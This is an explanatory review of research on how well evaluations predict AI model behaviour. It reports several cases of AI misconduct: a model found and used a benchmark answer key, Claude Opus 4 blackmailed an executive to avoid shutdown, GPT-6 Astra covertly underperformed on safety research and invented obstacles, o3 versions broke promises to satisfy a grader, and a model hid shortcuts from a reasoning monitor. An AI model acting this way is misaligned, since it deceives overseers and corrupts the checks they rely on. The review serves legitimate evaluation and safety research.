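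The best results for stated preferences come from *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute. Five leading models chose between every pair of 72 possible recipients of a donation. In separate conversations, a user asked the same models which of two recipients to give money to. The rank correlation between the models' own preferences and their advice was between 0.94 and 0.98. The models also refused more often to advise on recipients they ranked low, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.83.

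The preferences were much less useful for predicting how well the models worked. Slama and colleagues gave the models yes-or-no reading questions and told them that correct answers would earn money for a named recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate when the money went to a recipient they preferred, one was slightly less accurate, and two showed no clear difference. On longer tasks that required tools, the researchers found no evidence of an effect.

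This pattern makes sense because "which do you prefer?" and "which should I support?" are almost the same question, whereas effort on a reading test is a separate behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested effort more directly. They first used a series of choices to work out how each model ranked outcomes, such as policies a sponsor might fund. The rankings predicted 94% of further choices of the same kind. Seven models then wrote essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition in which winning would get a cause funded. A panel of language models compared pairs of texts without seeing the prompts.

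| Difference between the two prompts | How often the panel preferred the first text |
|---|---|
| A cause the model ranked high, against one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| An appeal to do the best possible work, against none | 76.8% |
| "You are world-class", against "you are skilled" | 61.2% |
| A harmful cause, against no cause | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from the 50% expected by chance (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). The other results show that the models could write better or worse and that the panel could tell the difference. So a list of preferences can be consistent, and predict other answers of the same kind, without predicting effort.

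This may not hold for every kind of task. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that models' persistence in a task that led to a donation did depend on who would receive the donation. Preferences may also shift when a decision involves more considerations. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one preference was much weaker when inferred from strategic games than from single questions, while concern about inequality was close to zero in both.

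### Staging a situation

If answers are unreliable, researchers can observe actions instead. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should study AI agents as they study people and animals, by systematically changing the situation and seeing what the agent does. They give the example of two negotiators who get the same discount, one through persuasion and the other through threats. Both would get the same score for the outcome, but an observer would see the difference in their behaviour.

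Staged situations have their own weakness, which is that a model may recognise that it is being tested, whether or not it says so. This is called evaluation awareness. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from March 2026 in which Claude Opus 4.6 was answering questions from BrowseComp, a test of web research, and noticed that they were unusually specific. It guessed which benchmark they came from, found the answer key and used it.

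Researchers measure evaluation awareness in several ways that give very different numbers. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, applied three of them to OpenAI's GPT-5.2:

| | Scheming tests | Reward-hacking tests | SWE-bench | Real ChatGPT conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised as a test when asked | 99.99% | 100% | 100% | 5.38% |
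| Stated unprompted that it was in a safety test | 26.80% | 1.20% | 0% | 0.018% |
| Reasoned about oversight | 61.87% | 76.03% | 29.06% | 0.12% |

Scheming tests look for covert misbehaviour, such as sabotage. Reward-hacking tests look for attempts to get a good score without doing the task properly.

For the first row, the researchers gave completed transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. For every type of test, including mathematics and private coding tests, the copy labelled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts as tests. It relied largely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to put the answer in a file called solution.py. The ordinary conversations it mistook for tests mostly involved people trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

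This row shows that the transcripts are easy to recognise. It does not show that the model taking the test had considered the matter, since the copy saw the whole transcript and was asked directly. The second and third rows come from the model's written reasoning during the task. One monitoring program searched it for explicit statements that the model was in a safety test, and another searched it for any reasoning about how someone would check or grade the work. The 0% for SWE-bench is expected, because SWE-bench tests coding, not safety.

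The 26.8% figure combines 15 sets of scheming tests that vary greatly in size. About 6,000 of the 10,000 transcripts come from one set, in which the model has an opportunity to sabotage a safety evaluation. GPT-5.2 stated that it was in a test in 43.7% of those transcripts, and they account for nearly all such statements. The monitor found none in eight of the other 14 sets. The overall rate therefore depends almost entirely on which tests are counted, so it would be misleading to say in general that GPT-5.2 "knows it is being tested a quarter of the time".

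A model can also recognise a test without saying so. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work in which Anthropic examined a model's internal activity. Signs that the model thought it was being tested appeared in about 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems and 16% of tests of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations. A monitor that reads only the model's written reasoning would miss some of these cases.

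Testers can remove many of the cues that reveal a test by replaying real conversations through the new model. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 labelled only 5.12% of such replays as tests.

### Recognition and changed behaviour

Someone who takes a driving test knows that it is a test, and may still drive in much the same way afterwards. Likewise, a model may recognise every test and act as it would anywhere else. What matters for a forecast is the difference between the two settings, which Vishwarupe and colleagues define as

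ED = P_T − P_D

P_T is how often a behaviour occurs in test-like conditions, and P_D is how often it occurs in conditions like ordinary use. The evaluation differential (ED) is P_T minus P_D. In a worked example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs, and its developer wants to claim that the rate in use is below 10%. If ED is −20 percentage points, the rate in use is 25% and the claim is false. If ED is zero, the rate in use is also 5% and the claim is true, even if the model recognised every test.

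They also prove that an average score cannot reveal this difference. Suppose one model always behaves well in tests and never in use, and another behaves well half the time in both. Over an equal mix of the two settings, both score 50%. More runs of the same mix would make that estimate more precise but would never distinguish the models. The tester has to run the same tasks in both settings and compare the scores. That is difficult when a task has no natural counterpart in ordinary use, as with many puzzles and elaborate safety scenarios.

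Williams and colleagues used a language model to rate, from 0 to 100, how much thoughts about oversight in GPT-5.2's written reasoning had affected each decision. The average was 50.5 in scheming tests, 72.7 in reward-hacking tests and 0.08 in real conversations. This suggests that these thoughts affected its decisions in the tests, but the ratings are a language model's interpretation of GPT-5.2's stated reasons, and those reasons may not be what produced its actions.

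Experiments that change how much a model reasons about being tested are better evidence. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, did this in two ways. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues' summary, covert misbehaviour became more common when the researchers suppressed such reasoning and less common when they introduced it. Awareness of being tested was therefore a cause of the better behaviour, at least in those tests. The researchers also trained models not to scheme, which reduced covert behaviour but made the models more aware of their situation. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when a model sees no sign of a test.

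In an experiment in Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Claude Opus 4 had access to emails at a fictional company, which revealed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. The researchers told the model to consider first whether the situation was real or a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was a test.

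The gap is very large, but the researchers sorted the runs by what the model had written instead of assigning the belief at random. Something else in a run's reasoning could have led both to the conclusion that the situation was real and to the blackmail. The experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research provide stronger evidence of causation because they involved an intervention. Their results point in the same direction as Anthropic's, so it is more likely that at least part of the gap in Anthropic's figures is causal.

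Anthropic's figures also show how a model's safety score can improve just because the model recognises tests more often. The blackmail rate was 55.1% in runs the model took to be real and 6.5% in runs it took to be tests. If a model takes half of all runs to be tests, its overall rate is 30.8% (0.5 × 55.1% + 0.5 × 6.5%). If a later version takes 90% of runs to be tests but otherwise behaves the same, the overall rate falls to 11.4%. To compare two versions fairly, a tester needs to know how often each one recognised the test, as well as how often it misbehaved.

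This problem affects the newest models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), the system card (the safety report published with the model) also reports more signs that the model knew it was being tested. If knowing this made it behave better in the tests, the similar scores could hide slightly worse behaviour in use. Its behaviour in use may also be unchanged, and the published scores alone are not enough to tell which is true.

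The same system card reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. This makes two of the three measures of awareness less dependable, because both rely on the model writing down what it is considering. Testers will increasingly need evidence that does not depend on written reasoning, such as the model's internal activity or a comparison of its actions in test-like and ordinary settings.

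### The same work under two descriptions

A model can behave differently in a test than in use for reasons other than recognising the test. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite a study by the UK AI Security Institute in which models' sycophancy scores differed by 24 percentage points depending on whether the user's message was phrased as a question. A test that used only questions would give a poor estimate of sycophancy towards users who mostly make statements.

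A more worrying example comes from OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026). Staff had noticed that GPT-6 Astra sometimes did poor work on safety research without telling them, abandoning solutions that worked and inventing obstacles. OpenAI then gave the model matched coding tasks, described as either capabilities research or safety research. GPT-6 Astra completed about 16% of the graded items under the capabilities description and about 10% under the safety description, so the stated purpose reduced its completion rate by more than a third.

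The gap became visible only when someone compared two sets of results for the same work. A test with only one description would have missed it, because a score of 10% on hard tasks looks like a lack of ability, even if the same model could have reached 16%. OpenAI's monitors, which watched the model as it worked, also mostly failed to notice.

The drop was associated with ethical doubts the model expressed about the tasks, some of which involved teaching other models to evade monitors. OpenAI considers that the model would arguably have been right to refuse openly in many of these cases, but the problem was that it appeared to be trying. The link with ethical doubts fits Zhou and Ackerman's result that a harmful cause lowered the quality of models' writing, although the models' own ranking of causes did not. OpenAI found that the gap grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training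 that rewards successful results, but did not find the exact cause.

An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap, even though descriptions do matter for its successor. Developers therefore have to repeat the comparison for each new model.

The check takes fairly little work, because the tasks and the grader already exist and only the description changes. To detect a difference between 10% and 16% reliably, a tester would need about 490 graded items under each description, and more if items from the same task tend to succeed or fail together. Deciding which descriptions to compare is harder, because a task can be described in more ways than anyone could test. Ordinary use can suggest some of them, as it did here when staff saw the bad work before anyone had designed a test for it.

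## What happens once models are trained or chosen on the proxy?

Developers use proxies to measure finished systems, but they also train many candidates and keep the one with the highest proxy score, or use the score to guide training. Either practice can make the proxy a worse predictor of the target, even if it predicted the target well among earlier systems.

### Choosing the highest score

A proxy score consists of the target plus an error:

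proxy = target + error

The candidate with the highest score is probably good, but it has probably also had a large error in its favour. Suppose the true quality of a developer's candidates averages 50 points with a standard deviation of 5, and the test's error averages zero with a standard deviation of 5. Proxy and target then have a correlation of 0.71 across the candidates, which most people would consider strong. If both follow a bell curve, this is what the developer can expect from the winner:

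| Number of candidates | Winner's score | Winner's true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60.9 | 55.4 |
| 100 | 67.7 | 58.9 |
| 1,000 | 72.9 | 61.5 |

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula. With an average error of zero, the expected true quality of a candidate with score s is

m + (s − m) × V(target) / [V(target) + V(error)]

where m is the average quality and V is the variance. In the example the fraction is 25/50, so half of the winner's lead over the average is error.

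Choosing from more candidates makes the winner's score more misleading, but it still finds a better model. A developer who only wants the best candidate should therefore take the highest scorer, while one who also wants to know how good it is should test it again on new questions, because errors on those questions did not affect the choice. A new test will not remove an error that recurs, such as a grader scoring long answers too highly.

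### Behaviour that raises only the score

The outcome is worse if a candidate can raise its score without being any better. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 gains 40 points by exploiting a fault in the test. A group of 10 will rarely include such a candidate, but a group of 1,000 has a 63% chance of including at least one. If one is present, it will nearly always win, although its true quality is only about average. Increasing the number of candidates from 100 to 1,000 therefore lowers the winner's expected quality from about 58 points to 55.

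Training can get to this point much faster than choosing among finished models. If a model finds an exploit by chance during reinforcement learning, each further success makes the exploit more frequent, until behaviour that was very rare at the start becomes dominant. Retesting does not help if the new test has the same fault.

### Reward models and over-optimisation

The best-studied proxy of this kind is the reward model. People cannot judge every answer that a language model writes during training, so developers collect a limited number of human choices between two answers and train a second model to predict them. This reward model gives each answer a number r. The predicted probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

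P = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

If one answer scores one point higher than another, we should therefore expect people to prefer it about 73% of the time. Developers use the scores in reinforcement learning, or in best-of-n sampling, where the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score.

We can test a reward model without further training by measuring its accuracy, the share of answer pairs in which it gives a higher score to the answer people preferred. But this test uses existing answers, while training a model to get high scores leads it to produce new ones, which may be unlike any in the test.

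Gao and colleagues measured what happens as a language model is optimised against a proxy. Human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models on its preference labels, optimised a language model against each one, and tracked the score from the large reward model, which served as the true target.

The small reward model's score kept rising, while the large one's rose at first and then fell. Researchers call this over-optimisation. For best-of-n sampling, the gain in the target followed the formula

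R = d(α − βd)

Here α is the initial rate of improvement, β is how quickly the improvement wears off, and d is how far the chosen answers have moved from what the language model would normally write. The square of d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n, d² is ln n − (n − 1)/n. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain peaks at 1.0 when the reward model picks from about 150 answers, and drops to 0.66 when it picks from 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it predicted the results well for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar curve, with log d in place of the second d.

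Random errors that follow a bell curve cannot explain the fall, because true quality would then keep rising with the score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the model may keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping. Larger reward models and more training data both reduced the problem. The researchers' formula also suggests that periodically retraining the reward model on new judgements would help.

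These curves come from GPT-3-generation models, and the target was itself a reward model, so they do not show where real people's approval would start to fall. But the rise and fall also occurs in other set-ups. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that a formula of the same form fits the results of methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's judgements as the target.

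### Does a more accurate reward model train a better model?

The accuracy of a reward model has turned out to be a poor guide to the results of training, although over-optimisation is a good reason to want accurate ones. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback, 2024) even reported that, among the top reward models, those with higher scores on RewardBench, the first benchmark of reward model accuracy, tended to produce worse language models.

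*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation. Reinforcement learning depends on differences in score between the answers a language model is likely to write. Suppose it writes a good, a middling and a bad answer. A reward model that scores them 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49 ranks them perfectly but provides only a weak training signal. One that scores them 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2 ranks one of the three pairs wrongly but pushes the language model strongly towards the good answer.

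Training is provably slow when the reward model's scores for the language model's answers have low variance, however accurate the reward model is. The minimum time for a given improvement is proportional to the variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles it. Because the variance depends on which answers the language model tends to write, the same reward model can work well for training one language model and badly for another.

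In one experiment, they compared a handful of reward models after putting their scores on the same scale. The target was again a strong reward model. These are the correlations with its increase after one pass through the training data:

| Property of the reward model | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Variance of its scores | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the language model's own answers | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on answers from an existing dataset | −0.51 |
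| Average of variance and accuracy | 0.94 |

The negative figures do not mean that accuracy is harmful. The researchers deliberately included a perfectly accurate reward model with very low variance, and training with it was slow. Accuracy also matters more in longer training, when an inaccurate reward model can start to make the target worse.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found that the usefulness of its benchmark depends on how the developer uses the reward model. Most of the benchmark's 1,865 items ask a reward model to find the one correct answer among four. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with results on tests such as mathematics and coding when the reward model picked the best of 16 answers. This makes sense because picking from 16 answers is much like picking from four.

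They also trained a language model with each of 17 reward models. Before this training, the language model averaged 54.1 across nine tests. Reward models that suited the language model raised its average to roughly 60, even though their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5. The benchmark scores could therefore be used to identify bad reward models but not to rank the decent ones. Some of the highest-scoring reward models gave little or no improvement, mainly because their developers had built them from a different base model than the one being trained.

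Malik and colleagues recommend applying the method behind a top reward model to one's own base model, instead of using the top reward model directly. Their results probably understate over-optimisation, because they reported the best version from each training run and so left out any later decline.

### An update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks before release:

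| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Mathematics, coding, chat quality, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences, amount of use | Users seemed to like the model |
| Expert testers | How the model felt in conversation | Some thought it slightly "off" |

None of OpenAI's release tests tracked sycophancy, and its safety tests mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. The company had discussed the risk for some time, but its expert testers did not explicitly name sycophancy. Some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI decided that users' positive response outweighed the testers' unease, and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

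The user trial was a weaker check than it seemed because it measured the updated model with the same kind of ratings that had helped train it. The update had added a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If people tend to approve of agreeable answers, training on approval makes the model more agreeable, and its answers then score better in the trial. As OpenAI points out, a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, so this looks like a case of the surrogate paradox.

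In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that the new signal and several other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI does not report an experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so it is uncertain how much the ratings contributed.

A rating given after one reply also misses effects that take longer to appear. In its first statement, quoted in the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It began withdrawing the update three days after fully releasing it. It then began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, and committed to blocking releases over concerns about behaviour even when user trials look good.

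### A penalty on written reasoning

A model's written reasoning is another proxy, because a monitor can read it for signs of misbehaviour. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for shortcuts, or reward hacking, accidentally applied to the reasoning too. The run did not contribute to any released model.

According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to such shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning during training. But features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

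If those features are a fair measure of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts rose from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell only from about 89 to 80. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have recorded a large improvement even though the behaviour was getting worse.

In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in the other run. The effect could be larger or smaller in a full-scale run. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

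### Test answers in the training data

Training can also spoil a proxy when nobody is trying to raise the score. SWE-bench Verified uses public projects, and developers train models on large amounts of public code. OpenAI first noticed contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks the company had considered almost impossible. The tests for one task require a new setting called "edit_only" that the problem description does not explicitly request. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that Django had introduced a setting with that name around version 4.1.

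OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task, with up to 15 turns to draw out anything they remembered. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash received only the task's identifier and reproduced details of the problem and the exact fix. GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them, so OpenAI had another model check for this in the strongest cases.

The 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 unexpectedly solved are worth 6.2 points on a 500-task benchmark. The best score had risen by about as much in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%.

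OpenAI concluded that higher scores no longer reflected meaningful improvements in real software work. Its evidence shows that models remembered some of the tasks, but not how many points this added, so contamination might explain anywhere from a small part of the recent gain to nearly all of it. Contamination can also distort rankings, because one developer's training data may contain more of the answers than another's. OpenAI recommends password-protecting published test material, filtering training data carefully, and using more privately written tasks.

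### Models that side with the grader

A model may pick up habits that happen to please a grader, or it may learn to work out what the grader wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested for the second in four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training.

They trained two copies of a version on invented documents, such as articles and memos. One copy learned that OpenAI's automatic grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while the company's leadership wants honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, in a coding task that it could complete only by using the tool. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise:

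| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Both versions broke their promise more often in the first column than in the second, the opposite of what a model that followed the leadership would do. The gap between the columns grew from 16 points to 78. A second test, which tempted the model to falsify reports, showed a similar pattern.

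They also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users and against OpenAI's leadership, though the increase was clear in some tests and uncertain in others. The versions differed much less when the conflict did not involve the grader, so the later ones had probably not just become more responsive to the documents in general.

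Training that rewards cheating had a similar effect on other models. In a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 86 points, compared with 33 in the original. The shift rose less in Kimi K2.5, from 2 points to 15. These results don't show how often the released o3 sides with a grader, because the o3 versions in the study had no safety training.

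In 2022, Gao and colleagues wrote that their models were not capable enough to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that their curves might not hold once models were. Before breaking the promise, the late o3 version sometimes wrote explicitly about what a grader would accept. Such a model behaves as its developers intend whenever the grader rewards the right thing, so a good score cannot distinguish it from a model that shares the developers' aims. To tell them apart, a tester has to create a situation in which the grader rewards something the developers don't want, without the model recognising it as a test.

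## Can replaying real conversations forecast behaviour after release?

A tester who wants a model to act as it does in ordinary use can build the test from real conversations. In June 2026 OpenAI published a method called deployment simulation, which replays past ChatGPT conversations using a new model before its release and counts how often the model misbehaves. After release, OpenAI counted the same behaviours in real conversations, which few developers of safety tests have done.

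### How the method works

Williams and colleagues describe a procedure with these steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model.
2. Cut each one off after one of the user's messages, removing the reply and everything that followed.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that the developer does not yet track.
5. Freeze the graders, which are language models with written instructions, and use them to estimate how often each behaviour occurs. These estimates are the forecasts.
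6. Decide whether to release the model, taking the forecasts into account.
7. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

If a user asked for a recipe and then asked what could replace the eggs, the new model might receive the first request, the old model's recipe and the question about eggs.

Replaying real conversations tests the new model on requests people actually made, in their real proportions and with the conversation that led up to them. It also gives the model few signs that it is in a test. But the test is open-loop, meaning that nobody responds to the new reply. The earlier replies come from the old model, and the new one might have taken the conversation in a different direction. Tools may also return different results if a web page or file has changed since the original conversation. And people may use the new model for things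 they never tried with the old one.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. It covered only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files. For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast 20 behaviours. Eleven were types of harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime. Most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results or falsely claiming to have finished a task.

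### Will a behaviour rise or fall?

The simplest forecast is whether a behaviour will become more or less common. The researchers compared the simulation with a set of deliberately difficult prompts, which OpenAI had collected from conversations where earlier models gave bad answers. If the new model failed on more of these prompts than the old one, the prediction was a rise. Both methods covered nine types of harmful content over three changes of model:

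| Change in the real rate | Simulation predicted the direction | Difficult prompts predicted the direction |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | 12 of 13 (92%) | 7 of 13 (54%) |
| Smaller | 8 of 14 (57%) | 9 of 14 (64%) |
| All | 20 of 27 (74%) | 16 of 27 (59%) |

The simulation did much better than the difficult prompts on large changes, which matter most. But three of the prompts' six errors on those changes involved extremist content, where every model had a perfect score, so the prompts predicted neither a rise nor a fall. The researchers counted this as wrong. On the other ten large changes, the gap was much smaller, with the simulation right nine times and the difficult prompts seven.

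Nobody knows before release which changes will be large, so the last row is a better guide to how often a developer can trust a predicted direction. With all 20 behaviours included, the simulation predicted the correct direction for 84% of the large changes.

### How often will it happen?

A simulation on representative conversations can also forecast a behaviour's rate directly. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports 60 such forecasts, covering 20 behaviours in each of three releases. The correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, which treats a doubling as equally large whether the behaviour is rare or common. The median error was a factor of 1.5. If the real rate were 10 in 100,000, a forecast with that error would be either 15 or about 6.7 in 100,000.

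Some behaviours are always much more common than others, which makes a high correlation such as 0.91 easier to achieve. GPT-5.4's real rates ranged from about 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies, and assuming that it would behave exactly like GPT-5.2 would also have predicted most of this variation. Across the 20 behaviours in that release, the real rates have a correlation of about 0.88 with the simulated rates and about 0.87 with GPT-5.2's old rates. Both sets of predictions have a median error of about a factor of 1.5.

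These six behaviours show how mixed the results were:

| Per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

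The forecast for lying about tools correctly predicted that the rate would triple. The worst forecast, which was 21 times too low, was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. A developer who compared that forecast with GPT-5.2's real rate would have expected the problem to almost disappear, but it became three times as common.

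The researchers had registered a formal comparison with the no-change forecast. For a predicted rate p, and K cases of a behaviour in N real replies, the score is

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

A lower score means the forecast made the real count less surprising. The simulation scored better than assuming no change on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse, so the test did not support the claim that the simulation forecasts better (p = 0.66).

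The simulation may still add something despite this result. The score gives common behaviours much more weight than rare ones, so three behaviours (lying about tools, fabricated facts and calculator hacking) largely determine the average. Without fabricated facts, the average would have favoured the simulation. Dropping a behaviour after seeing the results would be wrong, but a comparison that depends so heavily on one behaviour could easily miss a moderate advantage.

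Williams and colleagues also point out that the simulation beat the no-change forecast on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least 1.5 times. That comparison favours the simulation, because the no-change forecast is wrong by at least 1.5 times on every one of them. On the nine behaviours that changed less, the simulation did better on only three. The simulation is useful if it can predict large changes without too many false alarms, but nine stable behaviours are too few to show how often it raises false alarms.

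The simulation's estimates of harmful content rates were more accurate than those from the difficult prompts on six of nine behaviours (p = 0.047). The researchers do not treat this as confirming their hypothesis, because they corrected an error in the difficult-prompt estimates after seeing the real results.

OpenAI's summary describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as pre-registered. The company registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before it released the model, and a second set from an improved simulation on 20 April, after the release. Nobody on the team had looked at the real rates when it registered the second set. The first set did not significantly beat either alternative (p = 0.64 against no change and 0.13 against the difficult prompts).

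### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the test environment differs from the real product, or because people's conversations have changed. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by running GPT-5.4 on two sets of conversations, which gave them three rates for each behaviour:

- A: GPT-5.4 replying to conversations from GPT-5.2's period (the forecast)
- B: GPT-5.4 replying to conversations from its own period
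- C: GPT-5.4's real rate after release

B and C involve the same model and the same period, so a difference between them points to the environment. A and B involve the same model and environment, so a difference between them comes from the conversations. The total error is the product of the two:

A / C = (A / B) × (B / C)

Suppose A is 12, B is 8 and C is 16 per 100,000. The older conversations raise the estimate by half and the environment cuts it in half, so the forecast is only 25% too low. These two large errors happen to partly offset each other, so someone who compared only A with C would think the simulation worked fairly well. If people started using the model differently, the same environment could produce a much worse forecast.

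For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from the live product's. They say they have since corrected this.

This is good news for the method, because a developer can repair its own software but cannot stop people from changing how they use a model. It is also a good example for other tests, because most studies that compare a proxy with its target report only one overall gap, so readers cannot tell what to fix.

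The small effect of older conversations may not hold over longer periods. GPT-5.2's conversations ended in January 2026, less than two months before the GPT-5.4 sample began, and both models served the same product. For the typical behaviour, rates also varied more during one model's deployment than between successive models, although OpenAI was also changing the models' standing instructions in that time. The researchers therefore suggest sampling only the most recent conversations.

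The full breakdown is only possible after release, because B and C need the new model's traffic. But a developer can check the environment earlier by using the current model to replay its own conversations. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.5 before it released GPT-5.6. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the median error was a factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for dishonesty and similar behaviours.

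### Simulating a coding agent's tools

Tools are hardest to reproduce for coding agents, which may run hundreds of commands in one task. The files, servers and network connections they used may have changed since. Letting an unreleased model work on live systems would also risk the damage the test is supposed to predict, such as deleted data.

OpenAI therefore had another language model invent the tools' responses. It tested this on about 120,000 tasks that its own employees had given to its coding agent, Codex. A judge, also a language model, saw a real ending and a simulated ending to the same task and had to pick the real one. With no extra information, the simulator fooled the judge in 11.6% of pairs. The researchers then gave it four aids:

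- the original run, so that it could return the same result for the same command
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands
- a searchable collection of responses from other conversations
- access to network services that let it read but not change anything

With all four, the judge picked the simulated run 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected if it could not tell the difference.

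A judge that cannot tell two runs apart may still miss something the new model would notice. The original run also becomes less helpful when the new model takes a different approach. Replaying GPT-5.4's coding tasks with GPT-5.4 itself provides more direct evidence, and these replays produced roughly the same rates of misbehaviour as the real runs. In OpenAI's later tests, the judge picked the simulated run about 42% of the time for both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, so the simulations were slightly easier to spot.

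### A version that outsiders can run

Only a developer has its users' private conversations. To find out whether others could use the method, the researchers repeated it with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Users had agreed to share these chats in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

The researchers replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would show more of a behaviour, they were right 63.9% of the time, which is better than chance but a poor basis for choosing between two models.

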